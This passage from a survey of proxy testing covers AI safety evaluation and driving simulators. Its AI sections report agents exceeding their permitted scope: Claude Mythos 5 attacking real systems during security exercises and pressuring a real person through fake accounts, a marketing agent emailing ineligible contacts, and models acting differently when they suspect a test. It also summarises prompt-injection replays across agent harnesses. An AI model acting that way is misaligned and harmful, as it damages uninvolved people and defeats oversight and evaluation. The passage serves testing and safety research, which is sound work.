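*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, and its severity had a correlation of 0.67 with model size. A developer who tests a fine-tuning dataset on a small model and sees no harm could still end up with a misaligned large model.

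In the same experiments, models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. Comparing model sizes therefore requires measurements at several points in training, because two models trained for the same number of steps may be at different stages of this process.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

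A tester with several small models can fit a curve to their failure rates and extrapolate it to the target's size. Unlike direct transfer, this doesn't require the models to fail on the same cases. But the tester also needs to check the curve by fitting it to the smaller models, predicting a larger model's failure rate, and only then comparing the prediction with the measured rate.

The Gemma results are enough for a rough trial. The table gives three predictions for the 27B model from the smaller ones. The first two use common curves: a straight line, which adds the same number of points each time the model doubles in size, and a power law, which multiplies the rate by the same factor each time. The third reuses the 12B model's rate.

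| Prediction for the 27B model | Straight line | Power law | Same as 12B | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe answers** | 17.5% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| **Wrong factual answers** | 2.4% | 11.4% | 17.3% | 14.4% |

For unsafe answers, reusing the 12B model's rate predicted the target's rate better than either curve did. For wrong answers, the straight line was off by 12 points, and the power law was no more accurate than reusing the 12B rate. Three models are too few to show which curve is right, and the choice makes a large difference even when the target is little more than twice the size of the largest fitted model.

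Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, carried out a much larger test of extrapolation, although they predicted the errors of a detector, not the failures of a model. A *safety probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags something of concern, such as a harmful request. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families and measured each probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. With plenty of labeled examples, the error closely followed a power law:

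E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each model family, task and type of probe. For probes that separated true statements from false ones in Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%.

Wu and Wei fitted their curves to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the probe error for the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. Predictions improved when the fit included more sizes. For the Qwen2.5 models, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

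On the true-or-false task, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a probe error of only 0.056, so a prediction that missed by 0.02 would be off by more than a third. The constants also differed between families. Each doubling in size reduced the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral 3. A tester therefore needs several smaller models from the target's own family, and of the five families in the study, only Qwen2.5 had more than four sizes. Wu and Wei also predicted only one size ahead, a much smaller jump than from a small public model to a frontier system.

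These results are good evidence that some safety-related quantities change smoothly enough with model size to be predicted. But a probe's error could fall steadily while the model becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests, since a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. The 72% figure is therefore not an estimate of how accurately misbehavior can be forecast.

A forecast of the target's failure rate could help a tester decide how to search for failing cases, although even an accurate forecast would not identify any of them. If a stand-in fails on 2% of cases and the trend suggests that the target will fail on 10%, the stand-in's recall can't be higher than 20%, and much of the budget should probably go to testing the target directly.

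### Forecasting rare failures from the target itself

If a small model never fails, a larger one may be safe too, or the failure may need abilities that the small model lacks. Testing the target avoids this uncertainty, but a few hundred runs can easily miss a failure that will occur once millions of people use the system. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) run a modest number of queries on the target and extrapolate to a much larger number.

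They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it contains the unwanted behavior. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest queries,

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many queries has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. An exponent of 1.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%, so that query would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. Running each of the original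 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information and tested four Claude models with them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, their method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

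A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still warn of a problem that has not yet appeared in testing, though that error would be unacceptable in an estimate of the failure rate. The forecast relies on the test queries resembling those the deployed model will receive. It also depends heavily on which queries are in the test, because only the ten riskiest determine the curve.

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers to a single query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful answer, or a key word within it. This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities and leaves out harmful answers worded differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling,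 drawing answers from a version of the model steered toward harmful behavior and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

The calculation Jones and colleagues used is poorly suited to agents that take many steps, because an agent can reach the same bad outcome by many routes. A tester would probably have to run each task repeatedly instead. At the SWE-bench prices given earlier, running each of 900 tasks 100 times would cost at least $126,000, and 100 runs per task are too few to measure a probability much below 1%.

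## Simplified environments for software agents

A tester who can run the target model can still simplify what surrounds it. An agent consists of a model, a *harness* (the program that gives the model its tools and runs them) and whatever the tools act on, such as files, accounts and people. The tester can have a language model play the email server or the customer, replace a company's database with made-up records, or replace a commercial harness with a minimal one.

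Running the agent costs about the same in a proxy as in a real environment, so these proxies are useful mainly because testers don't have to maintain the real environment or risk the damage a failed test would do there. For the worst failures, avoiding damage is reason enough to use a proxy, because confirming them in the real environment would mean letting an agent attack someone.

### Tools played by a language model

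*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which tests agents without working tools. The tester describes each tool, including its inputs and outputs. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 uses the description and the earlier steps to write a plausible reply. In an adversarial mode, the emulator also receives the risk being tested and sets up circumstances that make a failure more likely. Another language model then judges whether the agent did something harmful during the run.

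To check the results, people read a sample of runs and judged whether the tool replies were realistic and whether the agent had really failed. They accepted 68.8% of the failures as ones that could happen in the real world. This estimates precision, but from human judgment rather than paired runs. The team also tried to reproduce seven severe failures from an emulated command-line terminal on a real one and succeeded with six. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 49% to 97%.

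Neither figure measures recall. An emulator has to generate whatever the tool's description leaves out, and the details it generates will tend to be typical ones. So it is likely to miss failures that depend on a real tool's quirks, such as an undocumented limit or a confusing error message.

### The same attack in another harness

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran prompt injections against agents doing software tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model types one command per turn. They then replayed successful attacks in two commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same.

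| Model and new harness | Attacks replayed | Still succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code** | 25 | 28.0% | 56.0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini, Claude Code** | 122 | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Code** | 98 | 35.7% | 62.2% |
| **GPT-4o-mini, Codex CLI** | 118 | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| **GPT-5-Nano, Codex CLI** | 43 | 9.3% | 46.5% |
| **GPT-5.4, Codex CLI** | 50 | 16.0% | 56.0% |

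Of the 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) still succeeded. If a tester had used Mini-SWE-Agent as a proxy for the commercial harnesses, this rate would be the proxy's precision. The test can't be used to estimate recall because the team didn't replay attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent. It also doesn't show how often randomly chosen attacks would have succeeded in the new harnesses, so we can't tell how much the screening helped.

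The drop could have several causes. The commercial harnesses have separate tools for different actions, so an agent might read a file in a different way and never see the planted text. They also have their own default instructions and limits. In Mini-SWE-Agent, on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, telling the agent to ignore planted instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A difference in default instructions could produce a drop as large as the one in the replay.

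Some agents also performed poorly in the new harness. GPT-4o-mini completed 63% of its attacked tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent across the whole benchmark, but at most 21% in the replays. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the attack, so an attack can fail without the agent resisting it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about as many tasks in Claude Code as it had before (56% and 53%), and 72% of the attacks on it stopped working anyway.

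Ordinary variation must account for part of the drop, but the study can't show how much, because each original result came from a single run and Nguyen and colleagues report no reruns in the original harness. If each of the 456 attacks had worked half the time in that harness, rerunning them there would have produced about 228 successes, and the new harness would explain only the fall from 228 to 102. The models ran at the setting that makes their output most repeatable, but commercial services can still return different answers to the same input.

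The automated judge also adds noise. When it scored the same runs twice, its verdicts agreed 90.2% of the time. According to human labels, about 29% of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. That sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the share among the 456 is probably lower. Still, some of the "lost" attacks may never have worked.

How requests reached the model seems to matter little, since changing only that moved the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. A tester could separate the other causes by rerunning the successful attacks in the original harness, then changing the tools and the default instructions one at a time.

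### Simulated users and faulty sandboxes

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong. An agent had to email quarterly updates to professional investors who were existing clients and had agreed to receive marketing. It had six simulated tools and 415 made-up contact records. A scripted manager kept complaining that the emails were reaching too few people. If the agent asked a question, the script returned a fixed reply that neither gave nor refused permission.

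After six such complaints, the agent had contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. (The paper's summary compares the 13 with 2 of 15, a figure from runs with only three complaints.) A tester who writes careful instructions for the sandbox could therefore miss most of the failures at a firm that never wrote its rules down.

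The agent's behavior also depended on the made-up records. With one set, it kept the consent rule and relaxed the rule about professional investors, but with another it dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. Voroshilov suggests that the agent sacrifices whichever rule excludes the most recipients, but this doesn't fit the first set, where dropping the consent rule would have produced 140 recipients instead of 94. Whatever the reason, a sandbox with unrepresentative data can produce a different kind of failure from the one the full system would have.

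The scripted manager is also a proxy. A real manager might have answered a question about consent by telling the agent to leave those people out, but the scripted one never did. The result of 13 out of 15 therefore applies to an agent with an evasive manager. To find out how well a simulated user substitutes for a real one, a tester would need paired runs in which a simulated user and a real person pursue the same goal with the same agent.

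The first version of this sandbox had four faults that produced no error messages. A search in a format the sandbox didn't recognize returned no matches. A misspelled field name made it ignore the filter and return the whole database, so an agent that tried to exclude ineligible people could email them by mistake. Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, which kept the agent from detecting its mistakes. Because the records were in the order the generator had made them, a broad search returned the 50 most compliant contacts, and the agent couldn't reach the ineligible ones.

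The ignored filter could cause spurious failures, and the record order hid real ones. Voroshilov found the record-order problem by looking for ways the sandbox might be masking the agent's failures, since no failing test had revealed it. The faults invalidated 6 pilot runs, and he discarded another 45. The analysis also had errors. A summary table left out one of the rules, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. He then wrote a script of fifteen checks to run before any further testing.

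These mistakes, and those in other agent tests, suggest some checks to make before a search:

- Send each tool correct, misspelled and malformed requests, and compare its replies with those of the real tool, including the errors.
- Run a script that commits each failure on purpose. If the sandbox prevents the failure or the scorer misses it, a pass means nothing.
- Run a script that does the task properly, and make sure that it can finish and that the scorer passes it.
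- Repeat some cases in the sandbox to measure ordinary variation.
- Count runs that hit a limit separately from passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short.
- Confirm from inside the sandbox that the agent can't reach the internet.

Passing most of these checks doesn't make up for failing one that matters. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, a log of every action can't support a claim about real customers if the simulated customers behave unrealistically.

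### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also notice that its environment is simulated. If it concludes that nobody can get hurt, it may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the tester will record failures that wouldn't happen in real use. The tester will also miss failures if the agent behaves better than usual, which it may do if it concludes that it is being tested.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for both problems by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. The researchers built 100 simulated security exercises in which a language model produced the tools' replies, and recorded how often agents tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3%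 for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, but Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognizing tests. A pass in this simulator is therefore weak evidence of how one of these models would act elsewhere.

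OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. Those attempts still broke the rules of the exercise, but we can't tell whether the model would have done the same to someone it believed was real.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect measure of what it has noticed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore look separately at whether models raise the possibility of a test and whether they can tell tests from real use. The difference between what models mention and what they notice can be large. When the team asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

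Testers can't discard every failure in which the model calls its surroundings simulated, because models also say this about real environments. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in the company's internal use of its agents. They recommend treating failures as important evidence even when the model makes this claim. This is sensible in a search, because wrongly keeping a case only leads to some further investigation. Estimating a failure rate requires more care, because a simulator that looks fake could raise or lower the rate.

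A passing result can be misleading even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered the malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, not that the attack would be wrong. A simulator that made the attack easier might have produced failures. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered the code in 8% of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could hold in memory.

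### Replaying real incidents

After two sets of accidents in 2026, researchers had known failures on real systems that they could try to reproduce in a replica. Most proxy studies instead start with failures on the proxy and check them on the target. Replaying a known real failure gives information about recall, because it shows whether the replica would have revealed that failure.

In July, Mythos 5 worked on an AISI security exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and its usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated person's software project and used fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world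 harm resulted.

For the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues started from the summary Mythos 5 had written of its own work shortly before the attack. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's owner was real and had no part in the exercise. The model then worked for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. It continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

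The replica reproduced the failure very reliably, but it started with a model that was already about to attack. It therefore shows how hard the attack was to stop but can't show how often a model would begin one. This may be why Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replay but almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 fresh exercises. The replay also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, a criterion that is easier to meet than delivering malicious code.

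The same study also tested asking the model about the situation instead of letting it act, a proxy that takes much less work to run. As the team added statements to the summary, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behavior didn't change. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do harm. A tester who screened cases with such questions would have missed many of these failures.

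Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Researchers later showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, and those copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged in its reasoning that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions.

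Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence, using a Claude model to simulate the tools in longer replays. At one point in the Mythos 5 incident, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A direct statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing the attack by the original route.

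A different change worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which had known the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In unaltered replays, the model acted against the company's system 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A replica that omits such a notice could therefore produce failures that wouldn't occur on the real system, even if it is otherwise convincing.

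The timing of information also matters. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Timing might help explain why a direct statement in the latest tool result worked for Anthropic, while 16 statements in a summary at the start of AISI's replay did not. The two teams replayed different incidents, so other differences could also be responsible.

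Replays can also show that a good outcome on the real system was lucky. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized its surroundings were real. In most replays, it kept going. A tester who had only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

It is less clear how well replicas predict the behavior of newer models. In Anthropic's full simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models delivered malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both figures could be right, but a developer who saw only one would judge the risk very differently from a developer who saw only the other. In Anthropic's simulation, the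 newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed failures this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of a real system with signs of a simulation. It has since added such tests.

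## Coarse simulators for driving and robotics

Paired runs are easier to collect for driving software than for software agents. A driving scenario can be a short list of numbers, such as the car's speed and how far away it is when a pedestrian steps out, and two simulators can load the same list. The simulators may still use different maps, car models and clocks, so in *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues compared the paths that road users followed in each. For one of their two driving programs, they used *MultiDrive* (2025), a tool that moves scenarios between coarse and detailed simulators.

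### What a coarse simulator leaves out

A coarse simulator that gives the driving software a pedestrian's exact position cannot reveal failures to detect the pedestrian. Simplified perception can also produce failures that the full system would not have. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) includes a test in which the coarse version turned off the filter that smooths successive measurements of a pedestrian's position. The car reacted directly to noisy readings, so a single bad reading that the filter would have smoothed out could contribute to a crash.

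Simplified motion can also both hide real failures and produce false ones. The simple bicycle model moves the car exactly where its wheels point, so the car never skids or runs wide in a bend. In experiments with *MultiDrive*, a car in a more realistic simulation did not follow its planned path, a kind of failure that the bicycle model tends to hide. The model can also produce false failures if its simulated car brakes more weakly than the real one.

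Long time steps can also hide collisions or create false ones. A car traveling at 25 miles per hour covers 5.6 meters in half a second and 1.1 meters in a tenth of a second. If a simulator updates every half second and checks for contact only at those moments, the car can jump past a pedestrian it should have hit. The car also reacts up to half a second late, which can cause a collision that wouldn't happen with shorter steps.

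Two simulators can disagree even when neither is especially coarse. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The safety violations were inconsistent between the two, according to *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023). A failure confirmed in a detailed simulator may therefore still not occur in the real car.

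### Choosing a simulator for each test

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier on paired runs to predict whether the coarse and detailed simulators would agree on a scenario, and used it to choose a simulator before each test. A scenario ran in the coarse simulator if the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. The evolutionary search kept the scenarios that came closest to failure, combined and altered them, and tested the results.

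The study covered two driving programs that also run on research cars. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian in one scenario and respond to a slower car cutting into its lane in another. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway. Each program had its own two simulators, one coarse and one detailed. The team ran each search method six times per scenario, for 2.5 to 6 hours each time, and counted only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator.

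| Mean confirmed failures per search | Braking | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse simulator only** | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| **Detailed simulator only** | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| **Detailed simulator with a surrogate** | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| **SimFusion** | 247 | 177 | 44 |

The surrogate in the third row predicted each scenario's score from earlier runs of the detailed simulator. The search ran that simulator again only when the prediction was too uncertain to determine whether the scenario was a failure.

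Searching only in the coarse simulator was by far the worst method, although it ran about two to four times as many tests as searching only in the detailed one. In the cut-in scenario, six such searches of about 600 tests each found no confirmed failures. A proxy's errors do more harm in an evolutionary search because the search keeps building on scenarios that look dangerous in the proxy, whether or not they are dangerous in the target.

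The paper reports that, overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as search on the detailed simulator alone. This figure comes from averaging the counts across scenarios, so highway driving, where failures were scarce, has little influence on it. By scenario, the ratio was 3.2 for braking, 1.4 for cut-in and 2.7 for highway driving.

SimFusion's advantage is smaller if we count kinds of failure rather than individual failures. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods, grouped similar ones, and measured the share of groups each method reached. SimFusion reached 94% of the groups for braking, 100% for cut-in and 88% for highway driving, compared with 60%, 83% and 77% for detailed-only search. The surrogate's 164 braking failures covered only 11% of the groups, so a developer would probably learn more from the 76 that detailed-only search found.

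### Where SimFusion's gains came from

Faster tests explain little of SimFusion's gain. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests per search than the detailed-only method (305 versus 320) but found 38% more failures. In the braking scenario, it ran 14% more tests and found more than three times as many failures. It must have reached the dangerous scenarios sooner or stayed among them longer.

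To test whether the classifier was responsible for the gains, Sorokin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the detailed simulator is needed, not just from having two simulators.

The results support a weaker conclusion. If SimFusion's 44 highway failures were 22% more than random routing found, random routing found about 36, compared with 16 for the detailed-only search. So about 70% of the improvement over the detailed-only search came from mixing the two simulators at random, and the classifier added the rest. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the simulators differ in which scenarios they show as close to failure, so a search that uses both may be less likely to get stuck. The study doesn't test this explanation.

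The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also less impressive than it looks, at 0.75 for highway driving. The simulators agreed on 62.3% of the highway scenarios, so a classifier that always predicted agreement would score 0.77 if the score treats agreement as the positive class. The trained classifier does provide some information, since its precision was 0.74, compared with 0.62 for always predicting agreement. But a tester with two simulators could reasonably try random routing first, because it needs no training data.

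Collecting SimFusion's training pairs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one braking search. Spread over six searches, this raised SimFusion's time per confirmed braking failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate method, including its own training, and about 142 for detailed-only search. For a single search, SimFusion would have needed about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than detailed-only search. With two or more searches, it takes less time per failure than detailed-only search.

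These times exclude the detailed runs that confirmed failures from the coarse simulator. Including them couldn't reverse the six-search comparison for braking, because even if every coarse run had needed confirmation, the time per failure would have been about 82 seconds, including training.

### What SimFusion missed

In the audit of coarse passes, 20% of the sampled braking tests and 16% of the sampled highway driving tests were missed failures. The published counts imply that the six braking searches ran about 1,010 tests in the coarse simulator. At a rate of 20%, at most about 200 of those were missed failures, compared with 1,481 confirmed ones. For highway driving, at most about 60 were missed, compared with 263 confirmed. SimFusion therefore overlooked relatively few failures among the tests it generated, but the audit did not cover dangerous scenarios that the search never reached.

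The paper's text says that missed failures were substantially more common than spurious ones in the 592 paired scenarios, but the precision and recall in a footnote imply the opposite:

| Implied by the footnote | Spurious failures | Missed failures | Simulators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autoware Mini** | 24% of scenarios | 13% | 62% |
| **FrenetiX** | 17% | 5% | 78.5% |

The agreement rates in the last column match those in the text only if the two programs' names are swapped, so the paper contains at least one labeling mistake. The footnote may also have spurious and missed failures reversed, in which case the text is right about which was more common.

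The audit fits the text somewhat better than the footnote, but it doesn't settle the matter. By the footnote's figures, 6% of the coarse passes were missed failures for one program and 18% for the other. If the two kinds of error are exchanged, these shares become 18% and 29%. The audit covered passes that the classifier had labeled trustworthy, so its rates should be lower than those for all passes. At 20% and 16%, they are lower only if the errors are exchanged. But an evolutionary search concentrates on scenarios close to failure, which could also raise the audit's rates.

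If most of a coarse simulator's errors are missed failures, a tester should use more of the budget to rerun passing scenarios on the full system.

### Adapting a coarse failure to the detailed simulator

Replaying a coarse simulator's failure exactly in the detailed simulator can be too strict a test. A pedestrian who steps out at a certain moment may cause a crash in the coarse simulator but not in the detailed one, where the car brakes slightly differently. Stepping out a fifth of a second later might still cause a crash in the detailed simulator. An exact replay would miss this nearby failure and make the original case look spurious.

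Koren and colleagues developed a way to search for that nearby failure using *adaptive stress testing*, in which a program learns by trial and error to control the conditions the car faces, such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor noise. The program earns a higher reward for causing a crash through likely events than through unlikely ones. It trains in the coarse simulator until it finds a crash, then uses that crash as an example when it trains again in the detailed simulator.

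The second round uses the *backward algorithm*:

1. Start the detailed simulator shortly before the end of the coarse crash, when little more has to go wrong.
2. Let the program vary the remaining events until it finds a crash.
3. Move the starting point earlier and repeat, keeping what the program has learned about the later steps.
4. Stop once the program can cause a crash from the beginning of the scenario.

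The method gives up on a coarse failure if the starting point moves back five times in a row without a crash. Many spurious failures should take few steps to reject, because the first attempts cover only the last moments of the scenario. The paper does not report how many failures this rule rejected, or how many of those were real.

Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They made the simulators differ in one respect at a time and counted the simulation steps needed to find a crash.

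| Difference in the coarse simulator | Coarse steps | Detailed steps after a coarse search | Detailed steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time steps five times as long** | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| **Positions and speeds rounded** | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| **Smoothing filter turned off** | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| **Much simpler perception** | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The coarse search reduced the number of detailed steps in every test, but it added many coarse steps. With the smoothing filter turned off, 112,000 coarse steps saved 26,200 detailed ones, so the method saves computation only if a coarse step needs less than about 23% of the computation of a detailed one. Turning off one filter is unlikely to reduce the computation per step that much. With much simpler perception, the method would save computation even if both kinds of step needed the same amount.

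The second round can also start from the program trained in the coarse simulator instead of from scratch. In the three tests where this was possible, it further cut the number of steps in the detailed simulator, to as few as 2,750. But Koren and colleagues saw other cases in which the pretrained program never found a crash and a fresh one did. They think the pretrained program's behavior had sometimes become too fixed for it to explore. They recommend trying the pretrained program first and starting again from scratch if it fails.

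The method also found a crash in DriveSim, a detailed industrial simulator from Nvidia, after 265,450 coarse steps and 4,060 detailed steps. The detailed steps took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that a detailed-only search needed in two of the simpler tests would take about 110 hours.

These results are promising but narrow. Each figure appears to come from a single search for a single crash, and the car followed a simple formula for keeping its distance, even in DriveSim. Koren and colleagues also warn that starting from failures found in the coarse simulator can make it harder to find failures in the detailed simulator that have no close counterpart in the coarse one. They consider this acceptable for finding one likely and instructive failure, but possibly a critical flaw for estimating how often the car fails.

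*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes a method that passes information in both directions between coarse and detailed simulators. A learning program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, and treats the result as known only after enough tries. It moves to a more detailed simulator when it keeps encountering familiar situations, and returns to a coarser one when it encounters unfamiliar ones. It also uses what it learns in the detailed simulator to correct its predictions for the coarse one, so it doesn't keep repeating the same mistake there.

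The method was tested on a four-by-four grid, where an adversary tried to block or hit an agent on its way to a goal. The detailed version had puddles in which an attempt to move worked only 20% of the time, an effect the coarse version didn't represent properly. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed version alone. The advantage disappeared once both searches had learned the grid thoroughly.

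Some of the failures are artifacts of the coarse simulator, so the method ends with a plausibility check that removes any that couldn't happen in the most detailed one. Checking each step separately takes less computation than replaying the whole failure, but a sequence of possible steps can still be very unlikely. For example, a failure that requires three successful moves through puddles in a row would pass because each move is possible, but all three would succeed only 0.8% of the time. To judge whether a failure matters, a tester should also estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

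The method is also far from ready for a driving program. It handles only situations that the tester can list one by one, and Beard and Baheri say its slow planning step limited the size of their grid.

### Requiring simulators to agree

A tester with no detailed simulator can run each case in two coarse ones and keep only the failures that occur in both. Suppose each simulator flags 80% of the target's failures and 10% of its passes, and the target fails on 5% of cases. One simulator alone has a precision of about 30%. If the two make their mistakes independently, requiring both to flag a case raises precision to 77% and lowers recall from 80% to 64%. If they share simplifications, they will often make the same mistakes, and precision will rise less.

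Biagiola and colleagues used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as *digital siblings* to predict how neural networks that steer a car would perform in a third simulator, built to match a particular small electric car. They searched separately for difficult roads in each sibling, then tested each set of roads in the other. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the bends, and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. A group with failure rates of 80% and 10% scores 8%, so only groups with high failure rates in both simulators score highly.

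The combined scores predicted failures in the third simulator better than either sibling did alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) gives three correlations with that simulator for each network: 0.46, 0.50 and 0.66 for Dave-2, and 0.74, 0.79 and 0.94 for Chauffeur. The highest for each network is presumably the pair's.

The combined score is better for ranking groups of roads than for estimating how often the car will fail on them. If the car leaves the lane on half the roads in a group in each sibling, the score is 25%, even if the car also fails on half of them in the target. A correlation across groups also doesn't show whether the siblings correctly predicted which individual roads the car would fail on.

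The digital siblings approach compares results from the two simulators only after the searches have finished, so each search may spend time on failures that the other simulator won't reproduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) introduced MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in both simulators during the search. It favors roads that differ from those already tested and on which the car strays far from the center of the lane by a similar distance in both simulators.

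The MultiSim study used two simulators to search for failures and a third to confirm them. A failure counted as valid only if the car also failed in all five repeat runs in the third simulator. Averaged over three driving networks, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator.

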